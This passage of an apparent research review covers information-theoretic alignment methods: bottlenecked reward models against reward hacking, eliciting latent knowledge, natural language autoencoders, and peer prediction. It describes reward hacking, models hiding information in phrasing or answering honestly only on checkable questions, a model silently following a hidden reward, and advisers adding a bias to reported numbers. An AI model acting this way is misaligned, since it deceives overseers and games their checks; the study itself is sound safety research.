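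The assumption that rewards are independent is also doubtful. Someone who learns that people dislike one blackout can infer that they would dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes form known clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. They argue that knowing the clusters helps little, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyse, either every outcome in a cluster is attainable or none is, so 1/p doesn't change.

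Much of the argument depends on this step. Suppose a cluster contains a million harmless outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If those chances are independent, at least one outcome is attainable with probability 63%, and the factor falls from a million to about 1.6. For real clusters, the factor is probably somewhere between those two values. The designer has to specify less when there are more ways to reach an acceptable result.

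The theorem covers an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective. A language model that has had six updates towards following its constitution is far from that. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the true reward can improve on an uninformed policy if the agent's optimisation is weak enough. They mention two common ways to weaken it, keeping a model close to its original version and stopping training early. SAMI's small number of updates does both, though Fränken and colleagues adopted it to prevent gibberish. However, limiting optimisation also limits how useful the agent can be. As an alternative, Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn people's preferences while the agent acts, so that the designer doesn't have to supply all the information at the start.

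## Information bottlenecks in reward models and in honest reporting

SAMI and its successors raise the mutual information between a text and a model's behaviour. An information bottleneck also lowers the mutual information between an internal representation and its input, usually to stop a model from relying on details that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data.

### What a bottleneck keeps

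Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 2000. Let X be the input, Y the target and S a representation computed from X alone. Training maximises

I(S;Y) − βI(X;S),

where β is the price of each bit that S retains about the input.

Suppose responses differ only in whether they are correct and whether they use British or American spelling, and all four combinations are equally common. A rater's verdict Y matches correctness 90% of the time and ignores spelling, so correctness gives 0.531 bits of information about Y and spelling gives none.

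| Features kept in S | I(X;S) | I(S;Y) | Objective, β = 0.25 | Objective, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.031 | −0.869 |
| Correctness only | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.281 | −0.169 |
| Spelling only | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.25 | −0.7 |
| Neither | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.25, the best representation keeps correctness and drops spelling. At β = 0.7, the penalty for each bit exceeds its benefit, so the best representation is empty.

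For text or images, neither mutual information can be computed exactly. Alemi and co-authors therefore replaced both with bounds in 2016. In the form that Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, use for image descriptions, training minimises

E[−log q(y|s)] + β E[KL(p(s|x) ‖ r(s))].

The first term is Barber and Agakov's decoder bound with its sign reversed. The second uses an upper bound on I(X;S) because training is meant to lower I(X;S). The encoder turns each input into a mean and a variance and draws s from a bell curve with that mean and variance, so a larger variance hides more of the input. The reference distribution r(s) is the same for every input, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

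For one coordinate with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A coordinate that does not depend on the input has μ = 0 and σ² = 1, so its penalty is zero. If a coordinate stores a yes/no feature as means of +2 and −2, with a variance of 0.25, the penalty is 3.3 bits, although the feature contains at most one bit. Moving the means to ±0.9 and the variance to 0.19 lowers the penalty to 1.2 bits, but the decoder will then confuse the two values about 2% of the time.

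### InfoRM

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is then trained to produce responses with a high predicted reward. If the reward model has learned that people tend to choose longer responses, the language model can raise its score by padding. This is reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising after the quality has begun to fall.

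Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a bottleneck inside the reward model. An ordinary reward model adds a single layer to a language model and reads off a number. InfoRM's added layer outputs the means and variances of a representation S, and a small network computes the reward from a sample of S. The stated objective is

I(S;Y) − βI(X;S|Y),

where X is a pair of responses and Y is which one the rater preferred. Since S depends only on X, the conditional term equals I(X;S) − I(S;Y). Information about the preference is therefore free, and only the remainder costs anything. In the spelling example, keeping correctness would cost 0.469β instead of β. In practice this distinction disappears, because the penalty that Miao and colleagues compute is the KL term above, which bounds all of I(X;S). The trained reward model pays for relevant bits too.

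For each pair, training raises

log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected) − β(KL for chosen + KL for rejected),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that the rater prefers the first response.

Observing reward hacking directly requires knowing the true quality of each response, so Miao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, in place of a human judge. It ranked pairs of responses to 20,000 instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on those rankings. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the rankings. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against each small reward model and tracked its scores from both the small model and the gold model. With an ordinary reward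 model, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, and reversed rankings made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout, with or without the reversed rankings.

The reversed labels are a favourable test for a bottleneck. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random cuts the information in each one about the gold ranking from 1 bit to 0.189 bits. But no feature of a response predicts which labels are wrong, so a reward model can fit the errors only by memorising individual examples, which the bottleneck penalises. Human raters also make errors that depend on the response, and this test leaves those out.

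### Outliers as a warning

Miao and colleagues noticed that when a language model began to exploit InfoRM, many of its responses were far from the usual ones in the compressed space. Reward models without a bottleneck did not show this pattern. They used these outliers to build a first warning measure, the Cluster Separation Index, which a developer could use to decide when to stop training.

A year later, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. They take responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning and compute the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of their representations. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

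D² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m),

which measures its distance from the mean in standard deviations and allows for correlations between coordinates. If the original representations follow a bell curve, D² has a known distribution. With two uncorrelated coordinates, a response that is three standard deviations out on one and one on the other has D² = 10. Only 0.7% of ordinary responses would be that far out. The test flags any response below 1%, and the share it flags is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. A model that has not changed should score about 1%.

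The same distance also serves as a training penalty called IBL. The usual penalty compares token probabilities with the original model's, so it discourages even harmless changes in wording. IBL allows any wording that keeps the features relevant to the reward in their usual range. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking appeared as outliers. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, InfoRM beat the ordinary reward model, and adding IBL improved results further.

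An outlier is not necessarily a hack. A response much better than anything the original model could write would also be unusual, and IBL would discourage it. The test can also miss hacks that resemble ordinary responses. For example, if the original model already pads its answers, more padding may not move the representation very far. Once IBL is part of training, the language model gets more reward from exploits that the distance measure doesn't detect, so a low outlier rate becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

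### A bias that the labels reward

The bottleneck removes information that doesn't predict the labels. It has no way to recognise information that predicts the labels for a bad reason.

Suppose one response in each pair is more accurate and one is longer, and the two properties are independent. Raters choose the more accurate response 95% of the time when it is also the longer one, but only 45% of the time when it is shorter. Overall, they choose the more accurate response 70% of the time and the longer one 75% of the time. Accuracy carries 0.119 bits of information about the choice and length carries 0.189, so a representation with room for only one of them should keep length.

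Miao and colleagues describe length as a spurious feature that is irrelevant to human preferences. That description fits cases where long responses win by coincidence in a particular dataset. But when raters prefer long responses, length is relevant to the preferences they recorded, and compression preserves it or even makes the reward model rely on it more. The gold-model experiments can't reveal this problem, because the same model provides both the labels and the final score, so both share any bias it has.

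### Reporting what a model knows

The same difficulty is more serious when people train a model to answer questions whose answers they can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, since it predicts the video correctly. The aim is to train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

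People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A direct translator reports what the predictor's state contains about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, and such cases can't appear in the training data with correct labels.

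Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would favour the translator. Several of their candidates rely on compression, counting the bits needed to write down a program. This count is related to mutual information but doesn't depend on the probabilities of inputs.

Penalising complexity is meant to favour a translator over a human simulator, because the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while the translator only needs to know where each concept is stored. But translation can become more complicated without limit as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. The translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its length grows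 in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules of thumb that people use to describe the objects grow more slowly.

**Make the reporter help to describe the predictor.** A translator contains detailed information about how the predictor works, so it would give nonsense if attached to a different one. A human simulator works with any predictor that outputs video. One can therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors, which in effect gives the translator credit for the bits it saves in describing the predictor. Take some invented figures:

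| | Predictor | Reporter | Saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex predictor, translator | 1,000,000 bits | 50,000 | 40,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Complex predictor, human simulator | 1,000,000 bits | 20,000 | 0 | 1,020,000 |
| Simple predictor, translator | 5,000 bits | 50,000 | at most 5,000 | at least 50,000 |
| Simple predictor, human simulator | 5,000 bits | 20,000 | 0 | 25,000 |

The saving can't exceed the length of the predictor. A predictor based on a few physical laws could be short to write down but involve a vast number of variables, which would make translation long. A bad reporter can also get the credit directly by memorising what the predictor should look like, then answering as a human simulator when a spot check succeeds and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This takes little memorisation when the predictor is simple.

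Consistency with people's other beliefs could help compress the reporter. If the predictor models the world as quarks, the reporter doesn't have to spell out which arrangements count as diamonds. It could specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and use a search to find a definition that fits everything else people believe. This could shorten the translator in exactly the cases where the predictor is simple. But a human simulator is also consistent with human beliefs, so the search needs a restriction that excludes it. Christiano and colleagues hope that training could find such a restriction but don't know whether one exists.

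A contest held just after the report drew 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two that come closer to the objectives above. One compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state must be sufficient to answer a large set of questions, but another model must be unable to reconstruct the video from it. This information bottleneck should make a person's reaction to the video hard to simulate. In the counterexample, the compressor computes what a person would believe and stores only that. This takes less space than anything useful to a translator because it omits every fact the person would miss. The shortest summary that predicts human answers is a prediction of those answers, which is also why the reward model preserved length. Computing this summary exactly may take too much computation, since the simplest method lists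 every possible world, and the center expects that the best practical compressor would mix translation with imitation.

The other proposal penalises reporters that are useful for predicting human beliefs. A separate model is trained to predict what a person would say from the reporter's activations, including on questions where the person is unsure. If it succeeds, the reporter is probably simulating a human. However, a human simulator could evade the penalty by scrambling its workings so that no other model can use them, which takes little computation compared with translating from a very large predictor. This is the usual weakness of minimising a lower bound on mutual information: the bound can fall while the information remains. Penalising the true mutual information would not help much either, because people are often right, so an honest reporter's answers also carry information about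 what people believe.

### A 2026 impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem formally. They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. Their version of the human simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator considers most probable. For example, an engineer might label programs as correct or faulty. If every training label is accurate, a model that detects faults and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict do equally well in training. Their answers differ on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

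The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training in a pattern the agent can learn, such as consistently preferring longer answers. In that case, every agent that earns the maximum reward under all conditions simulates the evaluator. In the second theorem, the evaluator is perfect during training but errs elsewhere. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

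The second theorem shows only that this may happen, not how often it would. It also doesn't cover methods that prefer one perfect performer over another, as the compression penalties try to do. It shows that some such preference is necessary, and the earlier counterexamples show how hard it is to find the right one. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which removes the translation problem that worried Christiano and colleagues most.

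### Hallucination and grounding

Researchers have also used bottlenecks to reduce hallucination in vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them. Here a hallucination is a claim that the image doesn't support, such as mentioning a dog when the picture doesn't show one.

Bai and colleagues place the bottleneck in the projector, the component that converts image features into vectors resembling word embeddings. They had noticed that hallucinations were more common when these vectors closely matched a few words and hardly matched the rest. Their method, AdaVIB, adds noise to the vectors and adjusts β for each image by multiplying it by

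−log(H / log|V|),

where H is the entropy of the match across a vocabulary of |V| words. An image whose entropy is 20% of the maximum receives a multiplier about 15 times that of an image at 90%. They trained only the projector, on 5,000 image–text pairs, and report fewer hallucinations on two benchmarks for both models they tried, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-1.5.

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the vision-language model unchanged and trains a detector on the outputs of all its attention heads, which move information between tokens. A bottleneck compresses these outputs into a small representation that predicts whether the latest token is a hallucination. When the predicted risk is high, the method weakens the heads that contribute most to it and generates the token again. The table shows how often, in per cent, a detector ranks a random hallucination as riskier than a random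 grounded statement, averaged over four models.

| Benchmark | VIB-Probe | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| AMBER | 84.5 | 83.7 |
| M-HalDetect | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| COCO-Caption | 75.0 | 73.0 |

VIB-Probe scores highest on all four, by one or two points. Much simpler detectors based on the model's confidence get scores of 57 to 78, so most of the improvement comes from examining the model's internals, which the other strong detectors also do.

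An answer can be grounded, meaning that the input supports it, without being honest. If a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the vault's camera, a description that mentions the diamond is grounded in the image, but it is dishonest if the model has worked out that the diamond is gone. A model that mistakes a cat for a dog and says "dog" is honest, though its answer is not grounded. In these studies, labels come from comparing statements with images, so a bottleneck trained on them can learn to detect ungrounded answers but not dishonest answers that the image supports.

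### Making text the only channel

Another proposal in the prize contest rewarded reporters whose answers helped a second AI guess the predictor's activations, because an honest description of the situation should make them easier to guess. But the Alignment Research Center pointed out that a reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions no human can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

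In 2026 researchers at Anthropic built a system with a similar objective. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. A verbaliser receives an activation h, the list of numbers inside the model at one token, and writes a text t. A reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

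E[ ‖h − AR(t)‖² ],

where AR(t) is the reconstruction. (Other work instead makes text the only path to a model's answer.)

This objective raises a lower bound on the mutual information between activation and text. If a decoder models h as a Gaussian centred on AR(t), with the same fixed variance in every direction, the log-probability it gives to h is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, and Barber and Agakov's bound applies. Relabelling invariance therefore applies too. If the verbaliser described every passage about dogs as "a baking recipe" and every recipe as a passage about dogs, and the reconstructor learned to read the descriptions that way, the error would be the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They rely on first training both copies on summaries written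 by Claude, and on a penalty for moving away from that starting point.

The starting point alone explains 30–40% of the variance in activations, and training raises this to 60–80%. The explanations also became more useful on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly, as when accuracy on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes in the phrasing but weaker evidence against swapped meanings, because a sentence about recipes could still stand for dogs after being translated into French.

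Another study tested swapped meanings more directly. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* calls an explanation plausible if it fits the passage, as "about dogs" fits a passage on greyhounds. It replaced the usual starting summaries with deliberately bad guesses in experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training, reconstruction was nearly as accurate as with the normal start, although the share of plausible statements had risen only from 0.08% to 0.7%. With the normal start, training lowered that share from 21% to 7.6%. So reconstruction rewards text that the partner can decode, and any truth in it comes mainly from the starting summaries. SAMI depends on its base model in the same way. Larger models might behave differently, since the Anthropic team's explanations improved on its tests.

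An explanation that quotes the passage is accurate and easy to decode, but it doesn't tell a reader how the model interpreted the passage. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the verbaliser activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, and its explanations then contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no explanation, accounted for 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system. The researchers did not consider the copying a major problem so far, because scores on their other evaluations held up.

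Explanations also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims, at a rate that stayed roughly level during training, while Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased. They think part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to predict a single activation. Suppose one explanation fits activations of −1 and +1 equally well, and another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the reward can't distinguish the two explanations. To fix this, their method, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation and rewards the verbaliser for the likelihood of the true one. This gives more credit for stating exactly what is known,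 but swapped meanings still don't affect the reward, just as they didn't with squared error.

Checks outside the objective are therefore more informative. Claims about the general theme of a passage were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Claims about what a model believes often can't be checked against anything. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned being tested, while the explanations described the scenario as constructed. The researchers could not verify that the model believed this, but they showed that such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

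Editing an explanation gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the words have their ordinary meaning. In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. If the words in the explanation had swapped meanings, the edit would not have predictably had this effect. A similar edit that changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

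## Paying for agreement between reports: peer prediction

A company that pays people to review restaurants or grade essays often has no way to check what they report. A developer faces the same problem when a language model answers questions that its supervisors can't. Peer prediction works without a known correct answer by scoring each report against another agent's report on the same question.

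Agreement alone is a poor basis for payment, because two agents who always answer "yes" agree every time without reading the questions, and an agent who expects to be in the minority earns more by hiding its opinion. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying each agent the mutual information between its reports and another agent's, measured over many similar questions. Constant or random answers then earn nothing, and an unpopular opinion can earn as much as a popular one.

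### Why distorting a report doesn't pay

Let X be what an agent privately thinks about a question, X̂ what it reports, and Y the other agent's report. If the agents don't communicate, X̂ depends on Y only through X, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(X̂;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

An agent can't raise its expected payment by garbling its answers (replacing some at random or merging several into one), whatever rule the other agent follows. If the other agent is truthful and the probabilities meet a mild condition, every strategy except a one-to-one renaming of the answers earns strictly less than answering truthfully. Garbling also lowers the other agents' expected payments.

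"Truthful" here means that the agent reports what it thinks. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent is correct or that it makes an effort. If everyone else guesses, careful work earns nothing, because no report contains information about any other.

### A determinant instead of a logarithm

The scheme assumes that the organiser knows how often each pair of reports occurs, but in practice they see only a limited number of pairs. The probability of any sequence of pairs is a product of entries from the table of joint probabilities, so the average payment under any rule that uses a fixed number of questions is a polynomial in those entries. Shannon's formula for mutual information contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial, so no such rule pays exactly the mutual information on average. An approximate rule might leave an error that some dishonest strategy could exploit.

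Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, solved this by replacing Shannon's measure with determinant mutual information,

DMI(X;Y) = |det U|,

where U is the table of joint probabilities. For yes/no answers,

det U = p(yes,yes) p(no,no) − p(yes,no) p(no,yes),

which is zero when the reports are independent. Garbling multiplies U by a matrix T of reporting probabilities. Since det(TU) = det T × det U, and |det T| is less than 1 unless T only renames the answers, garbling can't raise the determinant's size.

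Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally often correct, and two raters are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The table compares three ways of paying the first rater. The last column is the squared determinant, multiplied by 16 so that its maximum is 1.

| What the raters do | Agreement | Shannon's measure | Determinant payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully | 82% | 0.320 bits | 0.41 |
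| First rater reverses 10% of answers at random | 75.6% | 0.198 bits | 0.26 |
| First rater always says "yes" | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 0 bits | 0 |
| First rater swaps "yes" and "no" | 18% | 0.320 bits | 0.41 |
| Both swap "yes" and "no" | 82% | 0.320 bits | 0.41 |

To compute a payment from actual reports, the organiser splits the questions into two groups, makes a table counting the pairs of answers in each, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. Suppose there are eight questions, split into groups of four. In one group, both raters say "yes" twice and "no" twice, so the determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. In the other, they both say "yes" twice and "no" once, and disagree once, so it is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. The payment is 8. If one rater swaps every answer, the determinants become −4 and −2, and the payment is still 8. Kong gives a similar example where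 the raters' honest opinions tend to differ, and determinants of −6 and −4 give a payment of 24.

The questions are split into groups because squaring a single determinant would reward guessing. A guesser's determinant is positive or negative by chance, but its square is never negative. With separate groups, the chance fluctuations cancel on average. Each group needs at least as many questions as there are possible answers, since otherwise its determinant is always zero. For yes/no questions, this means at least four questions in total.

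### The minimum number of questions

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that with three questions or fewer, the only rule that meets the conditions pays zero on average. With four or five yes/no questions, the squared determinant is the only possible measure, up to a constant factor. With six, other measures are also possible.

They also found the least variable way to pay for the squared determinant. With four questions, it pays 8/3 if the raters agree on all four or disagree on all four, and each rater gives each answer twice. It charges them 4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once, and pays nothing otherwise. The truthful raters in the table would earn 0.41 on average, but about 80% of their batches would pay nothing.

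Letting the number of questions vary reduces the average number needed, but can create a new way to cheat. One such rule needs three questions on average. It sometimes continues the questions until the agent repeats its first answer, and pays more the longer this takes. An agent that notices can raise its pay by avoiding that answer.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extended the minimum to questions with more answers. If both agents choose among n answers, the minimum is 2n questions. If one agent gives star ratings from one to five and the other says yes or no, no rule with a fixed number of questions can meet the same conditions and give the first agent a positive expected payment. The determinant also misses some relationships when there are three or more answers. For example, it is zero if the probabilities of one agent's answers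 when the other says "okay" are the average of those when the other says "good" and "bad", even if "good" and "bad" are informative.

These results make the determinant impractical for free text. With 10,000 possible replies, it would need 20,000 questions.

### When everyone swaps the answers

As the table shows, swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't reduce the payment, which is an instance of relabelling invariance. The problem extends beyond these two measures. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no truthful scheme can pay the truth strictly more than every renamed version of it unless the organiser knows something in advance about how the answers are distributed. If everyone swaps, the reports look just like truthful reports from a world where the correct answers are reversed.

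They reply that renaming seems unnatural and risky and takes as much effort as telling the truth. The claim about risk is weak for determinant payments, because an agent that swaps all its answers loses nothing even if no other agent does the same.

A better argument applies to agents that learn gradually. If an agent reverses a share f of its yes/no answers at random, its expected payment is multiplied by (1 − 2f)². Reversing a quarter of them cuts the payment by 75%, and reversing half cuts it to zero. Reversing more than half raises it again. As with SAMI, the result would depend on the starting point, because small training steps would push a mostly truthful model towards the truth and a mostly reversed one away from it.

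Another remedy is to include some questions with known answers. A rater that is right 90% of the time will get most of them right, and one that swaps its answers will get most of them wrong. This works if the rater follows the same rule on every question, which Kong assumes. But a capable model might recognise the questions people can check and answer only those truthfully. The same problem makes it hard to elicit a model's latent knowledge.

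### When everyone makes the same mistake

Shared errors are harder to detect because they require no dishonesty. Suppose several models have learned the same popular beliefs, which are right on 80% of a set of yes/no questions. If two models repeat these beliefs, each earns the maximum determinant payment of 1. If one instead looks up and reports the correct answers, its payment falls to 0.36. The theorem about garbling doesn't help because this model knows both the truth and the popular belief, and it earns more by reporting the belief.

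Kong shows that determinant payments rank agents by how well their reports track the truth, if at least three agents are informative and their errors are independent once the truth is known. Models trained on similar text are unlikely to meet the second condition.

People take shortcuts too. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a big, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The paper also cites work on peer grading in which it was an equilibrium for everyone to use an easy shortcut, and no other outcome was better for all the graders.

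One reply is to remove the shortcut from the score. Lu and colleagues use a language model to estimate how much one review of a scientific paper helps predict another. A second version of their score uses conditional mutual information to count only what the review adds to the paper's abstract. On reviews from a machine-learning conference, both versions scored human reviews highest on average, followed by those from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. Conditioning on the abstract increased the penalty for the machine-written reviews. But a designer can remove only the shortcuts they have identified, and nobody has a complete list of the misconceptions that models share.

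A different reply is to have people predict each other's answers. Suppose 65% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction was that 75% would. "No" is then more popular than predicted, and a method that Prelec and co-authors proposed in 2017 would select it. This can work if the people who know the right answer also know that many others get it wrong. If every model holds the false belief, no score based only on their answers can reveal it.

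### Small models scoring larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to free text by using a small language model, which they call an expert. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. A participant with answer A_s earns

log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

for each other answer A_t, which is the expert's estimate of their pointwise mutual information.

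If everyone shares the same prior beliefs, honest reporting by all participants and experts is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ if there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population. An honest agent could then gain at most a small amount ε by lying. But even with four possible answers, modest limits on how much beliefs vary (1 nat for each of the theorem's two bounds), ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. A large pool also averages out only individual differences, so an error shared by the whole population would remain.

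The experiments used far smaller pools. In the training test, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one-sixtieth as many parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. Training on another model's direct judgments of the answers worked less well, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

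In another test, the scores separated honest from deceptive answers better as the size gap between participants and expert grew, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the other participant's answer. A misleading answer would then make its predictions worse and get a lower score.

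Detecting deliberate deception is easier than identifying correct answers. The next table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether individual answers were correct.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
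| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative ones. Averaged by subject, the scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it means the method still needs some labels.

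The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four Llama participants, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Weak experts could still identify deceptive answers when the participants came from different model families, so the method doesn't depend only on similarity between honest copies of the same model.

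### Judges paid by determinant

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of free text by having models judge whether an answer is correct, a yes/no question. One model generates answers and three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge them. The judges receive determinant payments over batches of eight tasks and adjust their probabilities of saying "correct" over ten rounds, while the models' weights stay fixed. A majority vote of the judges then decides whether an answer is accepted as correct.

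| Benchmark | Best other method, majority vote | Best single judge before the game | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

Chen and colleagues report gains of over 10% against existing methods on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The existing methods also took a majority vote among the judges, two of which were much weaker than the third on most of the benchmarks. Against the best single judge, the gains are about 4 and 8 percentage points. On GPQA, the final accuracy is still below chance. The weaker judges improved most, and all three ended with similar accuracy. This could be due to the determinant payment or simply to the judges moving towards a consensus. A baseline with the same three judges rewarded for plain agreement would help to separate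 these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

The theory assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the judges process their inputs separately, but judges trained on similar data can still learn the same errors. Two of the three judges are based on Qwen models, and one of those is the same model that generates the answers.

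They also prove that the judges' strategies converge to a unique truthful equilibrium. This can hold only near the truthful starting point that the proof assumes, because universal swapping and constant answers are also equilibria of the full game. The proof therefore relies on the starting point to select the truthful equilibrium over the others.

### Informative messages that aren't true

If the organiser does know the facts, they can directly measure the mutual information between the facts and an agent's messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) did this with eight language models and 39,569 messages. The model acts as an adviser that sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, but the adviser is rewarded when the choice exceeds it by a fixed bias.

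Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that if the adviser and receiver each respond optimally to the other, the adviser will be vague, and vaguer as its bias grows. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser in the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26. This conveys about 18% of the information in the true number when that number is measured to the nearest twentieth.

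Across the four positive biases, the models' messages carried 82% to 96% of the information, compared with 18% to 53% in equilibrium. (These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format.) But the messages were dishonest, because the models typically added their bias to the true number. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they would report 0.50 as 0.62. At the smallest bias, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of the truth plus the bias, even though a third of the prompts stressed honesty.

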